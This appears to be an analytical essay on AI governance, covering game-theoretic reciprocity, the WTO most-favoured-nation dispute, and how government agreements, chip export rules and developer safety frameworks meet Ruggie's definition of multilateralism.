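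Permanent punishment is crude because one mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit for tat, a milder strategy, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It was the simplest of 15 strategies in a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980, and it won. It won again in a second tournament against 62 other strategies, whose designers could study the first results. Strategies that never defected first generally did better than those that did.

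Mild punishment requires more patience, however. Against tit for tat, a player can defect, cooperate through one round of punishment, and then defect again. The player earns 5 and then 0 over two rounds, compared with 3 and 3 from steady cooperation. This pattern is unprofitable only if 3 + 3w is at least 5, so w must be at least two thirds rather than one half.

The game also reproduces Keohane's feud. If two players use tit for tat and one defects by accident, each copies the other's last move, and they take turns exploiting each other. They average 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and a second accident can leave them both defecting permanently. A strategy that retaliates only after two defections in a row would prevent the feud. Crescenzi and colleagues note that it would have won Axelrod's first tournament, but it came 24th in the second. More forgiving strategies are easier to exploit,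 so the best amount of forgiveness depends on who else is playing.

These results show what reciprocity could achieve, but the evidence that states use such strategies is mixed, as Dina Zinnes observed in 1980. Joanne Gowa, writing in the same issue of International Organization as Keohane, argued that states are less purely selfish than Axelrod's players, that their world is less anarchic, and that his approach neglects domestic politics. The threshold of 0.5 also assumes that the players have equal payoffs and that one successful breach gives no lasting lead, neither of which can safely be assumed for AI.

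### When a group does the punishing

When more than two players are involved, those not harmed by a breach have to decide whether to join the victim in punishing it. Suppose four countries each play the game with the other three, and A cheats B for a one-time gain of 2. If only B retaliates, A loses 2 in every later round, and the threshold weight on the next round stays at 0.5. If the two bystanders also stop cooperating with A, A loses 6 a round, and a weight of 0.25 is enough to deter it.

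This is the practical value of treating a breach against one member as a concern of all. It has a limit, because A may realize that all three will punish it for cheating even one, and so cheat them all at once. A then gains 6 and later loses 6 a round, which puts the threshold back at 0.5. The group's threat therefore protects members from being cheated one at a time, but adds no deterrence against a country that is ready to cheat everyone.

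Carrying out the threat also hurts the bystanders. Each loses 2 a round by ending cooperation with A, even though A had never cheated them, and each would prefer the others to do the punishing. Axelrod and Keohane called this the sanctioning problem. It becomes worse when the group cannot direct its punishment at the cheat, as Martin also argued. If one country exceeds a shared limit on training and the others respond by exceeding it too, they harm any country that is still complying. To avoid this, members need something they can withhold from the cheat alone, such as chips or shared research.

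The three-party series with costs can also hold together if the three rounds repeat with no known end and the others shut out any party that leaves. A has the most reason to leave just after its own turn, when its next three payoffs are −1, −1 and 4. Staying is worthwhile if −1 − w + 4w² is at least 0, which requires a weight of at least about 0.64. A then has to care about a benefit three rounds away, so an arrangement with infrequent favourable turns requires a lot of patience or a strong sense of obligation.

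### Conditional and unconditional trade concessions

Trade policy has long used both kinds of reciprocity, because most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment has existed in two forms. *US Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), a US paper for the World Trade Organization (WTO), the GATT's successor, recounts the history. The first US MFN clause, in a 1778 treaty with France, was conditional. If the United States lowered a duty for a third country in return for a concession, France got the lower duty only by making the same concession. John Jay, then in charge of American foreign affairs, defended a similar clause in 1787. He thought it unjust for the Dutch to claim "without any price at all" a privilege that France had bought at a great price.

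Conditional MFN is specific reciprocity extended to several partners, and it shares the weaknesses Keohane identified. If France had gained a privilege by lowering its duty on American tobacco, it was unclear what a country that bought little tobacco should offer for the same privilege. Every new bargain could also lead to negotiations with each existing treaty partner. In 1923 the United States adopted unconditional MFN, under which partners receive a concession automatically. It later pressed for the same principle in the GATT.

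Unconditional MFN relies on diffuse reciprocity. A country extends a lower tariff to states that have given nothing for it, and expects to benefit in turn from bargains those states make with others. The weakness is that a state can free ride by keeping its own tariffs high while benefiting from the lower tariffs that others negotiate.

The GATT combined specific and diffuse reciprocity, since its members bargained for matching concessions before the MFN rule extended the results to all. They usually negotiated over a product with its main supplier, which limited the loss to free riders. Suppose a Canadian tariff cut on cameras is worth 10 to foreign exporters, and Japan supplies 80 per cent of the cameras. Japan gains 8 and has good reason to offer a concession in return. The other members gain only 2 between them without conceding anything. Keohane saw institutional innovations in trade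 as attempts to secure some benefits of each kind of reciprocity while guarding against its weaknesses.

The combination always had exceptions. GATT members could give better terms to partners in a customs union or free trade area, and from the 1970s richer members could give preferences to poorer ones. Industrialized countries also worried about free riding, so several agreements of the 1970s applied only to the states that signed them. But the expectation of a return remained. Keohane pointed to the debates over when newly industrialized countries should "graduate" to full reciprocity, which would make little sense if nobody expected those countries to owe something eventually.

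### The dispute over MFN since 2025

In December 2025 the United States told the other WTO members that the most-favoured-nation (MFN) principle had outlived its purpose. USTR (2025), the office of the US Trade Representative, argued that MFN belonged to an era when governments expected their economies to converge on open markets. It argued that this expectation had been naive and that "trading nations must be able to treat different trading partners differently". It complained that two countries willing to cut tariffs for each other generally have to cut them for everyone, so they often make no deal. It wanted agreements that would bind and benefit only the members that consented, with others free to join later.

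The United States went further in March 2026. It proposed that members consider making MFN status conditional on factors such as market openness, fair competition and transparency, and called the existing principle "largely honored in the breach". That is too strong for trade as a whole, since around 72 per cent of world trade still takes place on MFN terms, according to *Fairness and Development for All Through Global Trade* (Giménez Larraz, 2026), a discussion paper by a member of the European Parliament.

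American officials have been making two complaints, which have different implications for reciprocity. The first is that some countries run large surpluses with the world as a whole, year after year, while keeping their own markets closed. This is an argument that diffuse reciprocity has failed by its own standard, because the benefits have not evened out. A trade surplus is a poor measure of benefit, since the deficit country gets the goods, but the complaint is at least about totals over time. The March 2026 paper also supports the suspicion that WTO members cannot check each other's contributions. By the last meeting of the WTO's subsidies committee in 2025, 113 members, more than two thirds, had not submitted that year's report on their subsidies.

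The other complaint concerns individual partners. IANS's *US Trade Representative calls for MFN reform, questions WTO* (2026) quotes Jamieson Greer, the Trade Representative, objecting that under MFN the United States would have to treat Britain and China the same, or Switzerland and South Africa. He said that partners differ in their trade balance with the United States as well as in reciprocity and unfair practices. Judging each partner by its own balance is a form of specific reciprocity, and it can make a healthy arrangement look bad. If A sells more to B than it buys from B, B does the same with C, and C with A, all three can be in balance overall while every pair is out of balance.

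The first opposition came from within the United States. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, wrote to Greer three days after the December submission (Senate Finance Committee, 2025). He wrote that only Congress could change the country's position because MFN was part of American law, and that rejecting MFN would bring instability to exporters and importers.

The European Union moved partway towards the US position. Its *EU Submission on WTO Reform* of January 2026 called for a debate on the role of MFN and its link to reciprocity and to each member's openness. The EU wanted to stop a few outsiders from blocking agreements among smaller groups, especially when those agreements extend their benefits to all members. It also wanted members to consider agreements that limit their benefits to participants.

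China defended the unconditional rule. Its ambassador, Li Yongjie, told a WTO meeting in October 2026 that MFN guaranteed equal treatment and kept trade from becoming a matter of power, and that members should not attach conditions to it through new exceptions. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported his remarks in *中方关于世贸组织改革须坚持最惠国待遇原则等主张得到广泛支持* (2026) and added that the African Group, India, Pakistan and Indonesia, among others, agreed on keeping MFN. China has an interest in keeping the rule unconditional, since a conditional one would probably hit its exports first. Weaker states support MFN for a different reason. They have little to offer in separate bargains and would otherwise depend on the goodwill of large buyers.

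The members have not settled the matter. The WTO's (2026) summary of the October talks recorded that they disagreed on whether to revisit existing rules at all. They are aiming for some outcome at the ministerial conference due in 2028, but Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) judged that, more realistically, they were keeping the discussion alive until the politics changed. Greer himself expected consensus to take some time.

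The American position supports Ramel and Tordjman's view that the Trump administration no longer believes in diffuse reciprocity, at least in trade. Washington might still accept some general rules. An agreement that limits its benefits to members can meet Ruggie's definition if its terms are the same for all of them, including any that join later. The United States objects most clearly to giving benefits to states that have accepted no duties in return. The same objection could be made to a limit on training runs, since a country that didn't join would share in any reduction of risk and could keep training larger models.

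## Government agreements on AI tested against the definition

No international agreement limits the size of a training run, but governments have made many other arrangements about AI. Ruggie's definition suggests four questions about each: whom it binds, what class of acts it covers, how much discretion it leaves, and which parties it exempts.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closer to Ruggie's definition than any other rule now in force for large models. It places light duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will,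 and can try to persuade the Commission that the model is an exception. Unless it succeeds, it must test the model (including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

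Among the EU's 27 members, the AI Act's duties are a generalized principle of conduct. The Act describes the class of acts in advance and names no company or country. A member government can't suspend the duties even if its own developer has fallen behind. The threshold also doesn't single out one or two of today's leaders, since Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is fifty times the threshold.

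The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its duties on models apply only once a provider places the model on the EU market, so a company that kept its best model for purely internal use could largely avoid them. Both limits apply to everyone alike, so they don't make the Act less general, but they exclude some of the uses that rival governments worry about most.

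An American or Chinese developer that sells in the EU has to comply with the EU's AI Act, although its government had no vote on the Act and owes no duties under it. The EU therefore imposes the rule on outsiders unilaterally. This slightly resembles imperial law over territories that never consented, but "empire" is too strong a word because a developer can stay out of the European market.

The Act is weak evidence about what a wider agreement could achieve. Few frontier developers are based in the EU, so most members gave up very little by accepting the threshold, while the United States and China would give up much more.

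### The Hiroshima code and the Council of Europe's convention

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, issued in October 2023, addresses the same kind of developer. It lists eleven actions, including testing advanced systems before and after release, sharing information about incidents, and securing model weights. These are general in content because they describe types of conduct without naming anyone. But the code is voluntary, and Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes its proviso that "different jurisdictions may take their unique approaches" to carrying it out, so a government could do almost nothing without clearly breaking the code.

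According to Natorski, 54 states and the EU belonged to the Hiroshima process's Friends Group by 2025. Endorsing the process's aims doesn't bind members to any duty, so a larger group doesn't make the code more multilateral in Ruggie's sense. Since 2025, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has collected voluntary reports from developers. These at least let outsiders compare what companies claim to do.

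The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 members, drafted a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, and opened it for signature in September 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan and several other countries outside Europe took part in the drafting, and any state may seek to join. The parties must keep their public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

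The treaty is much looser about private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. Each party can either apply the treaty's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". A party also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security. A government could ratify it without changing how its leading developers train their models.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together to agree on the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Sources differ on who signed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy, lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms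 sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) counts six countries, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding Sakana AI.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Two of the leading American developers have therefore made promises to foreign governments in an agreement that their own government has not signed.

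Developers make two fairly firm promises in the text. They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and they will install mechanisms to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". The second promise covers internal deployment, which the AI Act largely does not cover. The text has no clause releasing a signatory when a rival pulls ahead. However, a company that installed a shutdown mechanism and never used it would still have kept its promise.

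The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows in no outside evaluators today could argue that its existing practices don't require it to start.

The governments' clearest commitment is to give whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns without fear of retaliation. They promise less on incidents, where the signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They also commit to strict compliance with safety standards, but each country's own authorities set or recognize those standards, so two signatories could comply with quite different rules.

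The declaration does not define a frontier model or set any deadline. Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk, and reported the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that it lacks teeth, which is fair as far as enforcement goes. Under Ruggie's definition, the more serious weakness is that each signatory decides for itself when outside testing is appropriate.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

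China has put its efforts into a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and its founders established it in Shanghai a year later. The Chinese government said its purposes were to cooperate on innovation, help countries with little AI capacity, and align policies, rules and technical standards more closely.

None of these purposes obliges a member to test a model, hold back a training run or report an accident. A charter can require members to attend meetings and pay dues, but those are duties to the organization and do not concern AI. The founders of the International Telegraph Union, by contrast, adopted common rules on lines, codes and charges at the outset. The new organization would meet Ruggie's definition with respect to AI if its members adopted comparable rules. China may intend this, since President Xi Jinping called for shared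 governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai that same July.

China's earlier Global AI Governance Initiative, from October 2023, includes something closer to a rule of conduct. Natorski quotes its provision that countries should respect other countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws" when supplying them with AI products. This applies to a class of acts, whoever the supplier is, but its content comes entirely from each buyer's own law, so it protects national discretion instead of limiting it.

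### American chip exports

The United States has relied more on control over advanced chips than on common rules. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. The remaining countries, well over a hundred, each faced a cap that came to about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027.

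The tiers were general in some ways, since every country in the middle tier started with the same cap. But the rule named the favoured countries, and only ten of the 27 EU members were on the list. It also allowed bargaining, because a middle-tier government could double its cap by signing an arrangement with the United States on export controls and technology security.

The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department objected, among other things, that the rule gave dozens of countries "second-tier status". In the same week Trump visited the Gulf, where the administration negotiated with individual governments. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The rule would have allowed it about a tenth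 of that number over three years.

In return, the Emirates promised to prevent diversion of the technology and to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. The actual licences were smaller and came later. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized two state-backed companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. No other country gained a right to the same terms.

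Chip sales to China have proceeded separately. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its second-tier H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a quarter of the proceeds. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent as saying that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

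Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres in other countries, and the Commerce Department moved to restrict this in November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

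### How far the comparison with Schacht holds

The Gulf deals closely resemble Schacht's New Plan, under which Germany negotiated separately with each trading partner. The United States likewise bargained over quantities with one government at a time. Both arrangements also brought business back to the stronger country. Germany's partners spent what it owed them mainly on German goods, and the Emirates promised to invest in the United States as part of their deal.

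The Emirates, though, pays for its chips in ordinary money, and no clearing account forces it to spend in America what it earns there. Its dependence comes from wanting the next generation of chips. If Washington stopped deliveries, the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working, at least until they were out of date. Germany's partners were worse off because they had already delivered their goods.

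A published licensing rule has less in common with Schacht's system. Data centre operators in Malaysia and Brazil can read the rule on remote access, and they face the same requirement. They can account for it in their plans or complain if officials misapply it, whereas a government left out of a private bargain has no text to cite.

Publication does not make the rule multilateral. It singles out customers from one country and binds only the American government, which can change it at will. The three tiers lasted four months on paper. A GATT member that withdrew a tariff concession had to answer to the other members, but the United States had no comparable obligation to anyone abroad when it dropped the tiers.

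Licensing can also bring bargaining back. A rule may specify who must apply for a licence but not who gets one, and officials can make approval depend on whatever else the two governments are negotiating. When a reporter asked Bessent about differences within the administration over chips, he replied that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", which does not suggest a fixed standard. The comparison with Schacht therefore fits the Gulf deals best and the H200 sales in part. The tiers and the remote-access rule are better described as unilateral discrimination under published rules.

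### The US–China channel for AI incidents

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two governments that matter most in AI governance agreed, during Xi's visit to Washington in September, to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".

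The channel came out of a wider negotiation. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the preparatory talks within the two countries' consultations on economic and trade issues. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists the other results of the visit, including a two-month extension of the trade truce, further work on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods, and Chinese purchases of American coal. The American account is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Neither government said it agreed to the channel in exchange for coal purchases or tariff cuts, so it would be wrong to call it a trade, but its future may depend on the rest of the relationship.

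Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He also wanted the channel to let each government quickly alert the other if something went badly wrong with one of its own models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. California's law, by comparison, defines the incidents and sets deadlines in days and hours.

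The main public result of November came from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on the 19th, after which Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first said the agreement covered "any military decisions", then "major military actions", which is much narrower. Biden and Xi made a similar statement in 2024, limited to the use of nuclear weapons.

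China's official account was more cautious. The foreign ministry recorded Xi's call to keep AI under human control but described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) found that neither side had explained how the understanding would work nine days after the meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

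Neither the channel nor the military understanding can be multilateral, because each has only two parties. The content of the military understanding is still surprisingly close to a general rule. Bessent insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect it, which is roughly what Ruggie meant by a rule that holds regardless of strategic exigencies. Trump was less reassuring in Shenzhen. A general rule has to hold after the people who made it have left office, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes him as promising Xi that there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

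### Results of the test

The table applies the four questions to each arrangement as it stood in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Whom does it bind? | What acts does it cover? | How much discretion does it leave? | Which parties does it except? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 27 members and any provider selling in the EU | Providing general-purpose models, with heavier duties above 10^25 FLOP | Limited, with a central enforcer | None by name | General among members, imposed on outsiders |
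| Hiroshima code | Nobody legally | Developing and releasing advanced AI | Nearly complete | None by name | General in content, but not binding |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Mainly public authorities' use of AI | Wide for private companies and national security | None by name | General, but weak on frontier developers |
| Paris Call | Its signatories, politically | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, testing and reporting | Wide, especially on outside testing | None by name | General in form, with weak duties |
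| World AI Cooperation Organization | Its members | On its announced purposes, none in training or deployment | Not applicable without a rule on AI | Not applicable | An organization without a general rule on AI |
| Chip tiers of January 2025 (withdrawn) | The United States and its exporters | Exporting advanced chips | Some, through licences and side agreements | Countries sorted by name | Unilateral and discriminatory |
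| Gulf chip agreements | The United States and one partner at a time | Agreed quantities for named buyers | Wide for the supplier | Terms differ by partner | Bilateral, the closest to Schacht |
| Remote-access rule of November 2026 | The United States and holders of its chips | Supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies | Licence decisions | Singles out Chinese customers | Unilateral and discriminatory |
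| US–China incident channel | Two states | "AI incidents", without a definition | Nearly complete | None by name | Bilateral, with its content unsettled |

Outside the EU, no arrangement combines general rules with strong enforcement. The United States can stop a shipment of chips, but it decides who receives them. The Hiroshima code applies to every advanced developer, but developers can ignore it without penalty. The EU's AI Act is both general and enforceable, but it relies on a central authority that already had power over its members, and no such authority exists globally.

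### Shared language and shared rules

Natorski also applies Ruggie's definition to AI, but looks for the generalized principles in how texts from the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, NATO and other bodies describe AI. The chapter finds three principles, which Natorski calls epochalism (presenting AI as the start of a new era), determinism (treating its spread as inevitable) and dialectics (constantly pairing its opportunities with its risks). As an example of dialectics, the declaration of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley in England in 2023, both welcomed "enormous global opportunities" and warned of catastrophic harm.

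Epochalism and the claim that AI is inevitable are examples of beliefs about AI, whereas Ruggie's principles are rules about how states should act. A government can disagree with the claim that AI is inevitable, but it cannot violate it, and no other government could demand that it comply. The most-favoured-nation rule determined what tariff Canada should charge on a Japanese camera, but epochalism does not specify what any government should do about a training run.

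Natorski quotes the definition only as far as "a class of actions", which leaves out the words about particular interests and strategic exigencies. Those words require a government to keep to a principle even when doing so hurts its interests. A government can go on describing AI as a mixture of risk and opportunity while its rival overtakes it, because the description requires no sacrifice. The belief that AI is inevitable and will transform the world also supports opposite policies, since it is a reason both to negotiate limits and to race.

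Natorski's approach still has some merit. Ruggie treats indivisibility as a social construction, so governments have to start treating a danger as common before they will accept duties about it. Shared descriptions of AI may help them do that. Natorski accepts that the practical consequences of the three principles are unsettled, which fits the idea that the principles come before rules of conduct and do not replace them.

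Other evidence in the chapter suggests that agreement on wording can achieve little. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one promoted by the United States and the other by China. Two separate groups of supporters followed, one led by the United States and Morocco with about 70 states, the other led by China and Zambia with about 80. Natorski also finds that governments keep control of the agenda, the final negotiations and the implementation, even where companies and civil society take part. That finding agrees with the table on the question of discretion.

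### Too many declarations

Floridi argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect in the International Governance* that an excess of declarations is as serious a problem for AI governance as the shortage of rules that critics usually complain about. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley declaration. Further statements followed in Seoul and Paris, and 88 countries and international organizations adopted another in New Delhi in 2026. Floridi compares this to printing money, because if governments keep issuing declarations without adding any capacity to enforce them, each new one has less influence on what anyone does.

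Floridi calls the result a crying wolf effect. The villagers in Aesop's fable stopped believing the shepherd boy because he lied, whereas the warnings in AI governance may be true, but people learn that no action will follow. Floridi thinks this is worse than useless, because the public assumes that somebody is in control while campaigners spend their limited time drafting principles.

Not all non-binding texts are pointless on this account. "Iterative" soft law leads towards binding rules, as earlier data protection guidelines led to the EU's privacy law. "Substitutive" soft law takes the place of binding rules. Floridi offers four signs for telling them apart when governments are still drafting a text:

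- a review mechanism or expiry date
- a timetable for a binding instrument
- specific responsibilities for identifiable actors
- some duty to monitor or report

Based on these signs, Floridi considers the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts substitutive. Only the OECD's AI principles arguably count as iterative.

The Paris Call of November 2026 does somewhat better than those five. It gives developers and governments different responsibilities, and its signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. But it has no review date and no timetable for a binding agreement, so it shows at most two of the four signs.

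Floridi's argument is stronger as a diagnosis than as a prediction. Floridi describes the four signs as necessary, yet the OECD principles influenced the AI Act without any timetable for a binding law. The evidence that repeated declarations lose their force comes mostly from elsewhere, such as studies of tornado warnings and the record of corporate self-regulation between 2004 and 2019. Floridi says the claim would be refuted by evidence that successive declarations have made binding agreements more likely. It is probably too early to tell whether they have done so for AI.

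Enforcement and generality are also separate. Stronger penalties would not make the Gulf chip agreements multilateral, and a general rule can exist for some time before anyone enforces it. Floridi's remedy of fewer institutions with more authority would help only if those institutions applied the same rules to the United States and China as to everyone else.

### Guterres's call for a global framework

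On 23 November 2026, two weeks after the Paris Call, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. He also wanted independent oversight to support it, Al Jazeera reported (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A deadline and independent oversight would supply some of what Floridi finds missing from earlier declarations. But Guterres can only propose a framework, and countries would have to negotiate its duties and decide whether to accept them.

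The American position makes those negotiations difficult. Four days before Guterres spoke, Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. His administration had preferred a voluntary accord with American companies, signed in September. China supports shared rules in principle but objects to letting outsiders examine its companies' models, which independent oversight would probably require. The other countries might be able to agree on a general rule within a year, but if the United States and China both stayed out, it would apply to very few of the developers that train the largest models.

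## Developers' safety commitments and the clauses that release them

Governments have not agreed to limit training, but several developers have published safety promises. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a document, usually called a safety framework, that describes dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will apply to models that have them. A few sentences in each document determine whether the promises still apply when a rival moves ahead.

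### Applying a definition for states to companies

Ruggie wrote about states, but his conditions on rules make sense for any parties that compete and might break their word. Three developers that owed each other the same duty, regardless of their interests or the state of the AI race, would meet his definition with "developers" in place of "states".

A safety framework is a unilateral promise, like Britain's tariff cuts in the nineteenth century. It falls short of multilateralism as Ruggie defines it because one company writes it alone and no other company owes anything under it. Its content can still be general. A useful test is to ask what developers would have to do if they all adopted the same wording.

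Developers who want to make a joint promise face a legal obstacle. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a pact to hold back large training runs could look like such an agreement. A company takes less legal risk if it watches its rivals and adjusts its own policy, which favours separate promises that depend on what rivals do. The government can reduce the problem by bringing the companies together itself. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, would help lead the White House's work on AI. His role probably makes a federal case against common safety standards less likely, though private plaintiffs could still sue.

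Investors can make a pause expensive. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expects public shareholders to make those decisions harder.

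Companies also have a government above them that can enforce their promises. California's law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the California law and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic also covers legal definitions and thresholds in separate compliance documents. Each company can therefore revise its voluntary framework without necessarily changing its legal obligations. However, no government is above both an American developer and a Chinese one.

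### Risk, participation and rivals

A duty may depend on measured risk. For example, a developer could promise to protect any model against theft if tests show that the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The rule is general because it applies equally to the leader and to a company in fifth place, even in the middle of a race. Its main weakness is that whoever designs the test largely decides when the duty begins.

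A duty may instead depend on enough others joining. A developer could promise to cap its training runs once the five largest developers have accepted the same cap, as many treaties take effect only after a set number of states ratify them. Such a promise can also be general if the number and the terms are fixed in advance and are the same for all. Once the fifth developer has joined, no developer may leave just because a competitor is doing well under the cap.

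A strategy-contingent commitment lapses when the developer that made it judges that a rival has moved ahead. It therefore does not meet Ruggie's requirement that principles of conduct apply regardless of strategic exigencies, and it lapses when other developers most want to rely on it.

A clause that releases a developer from its safety commitment when a rival builds a better model differs from retaliation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, though both depend on what rivals do. In the game, players retaliate against a breach, and the threat of retaliation makes cheating unprofitable. The other player can avoid retaliation by complying. A company that builds a better model while keeping to every rule has breached nothing, and it could bring its rival's commitment back into force only by giving up its lead.

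### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI issued the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability in an area such as cyberattacks. For "Critical" capability, it also requires them during development. Both requirements depend on measured risk, and neither mentions OpenAI's position relative to its competitors.

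A later section, headed "Marginal risk", brings in rivals. It deals with a frontier developer that develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the level of safeguards that it requires in that area, but only if it:

- assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
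- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim

OpenAI's reason is that the rival's action would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

The clause is strategy-contingent, but only narrowly. OpenAI remains bound if a rival pulls ahead with good safeguards. It also remains bound while it is unsure what a rival has done, because it has to confirm this before relaxing anything. In its public announcement, OpenAI mentioned only a rival that "releases" a system, but the framework also covers one that develops a system without releasing it. That would be difficult to confirm, because internal models leave few public traces.

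The conditions would restrain OpenAI less than they seem to. Once one dangerous model is available, a second adds less to the total risk, so OpenAI could honestly find no meaningful increase. Suppose three developers all have OpenAI's clause and protect their models at level 8 on a scale of 10. An outsider then releases a similar model at level 3. Each of the three may then be able to justify a drop to level 4, since it would still be more careful than the outsider. If they all did, four models would be weakly protected because the least careful developer's release let the others lower their protections.

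OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The three special conditions do not apply to that judgement.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the release clause soon after OpenAI published it. The online review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a more basic objection. It praises the clearer structure but notes that the safeguards sections generally do not specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If that is right, OpenAI hardly needs the release clause, because it could reach the same result by judging weaker safeguards sufficient.

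Events in 2026 were the hardest test so far of the risk-based duties. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (a stage of post-training that rewards good outputs) and its largest frontier run. OpenAI also made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which required about 20 per cent extra computing. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the first for any of its models, and said that the rating required stronger safeguards.

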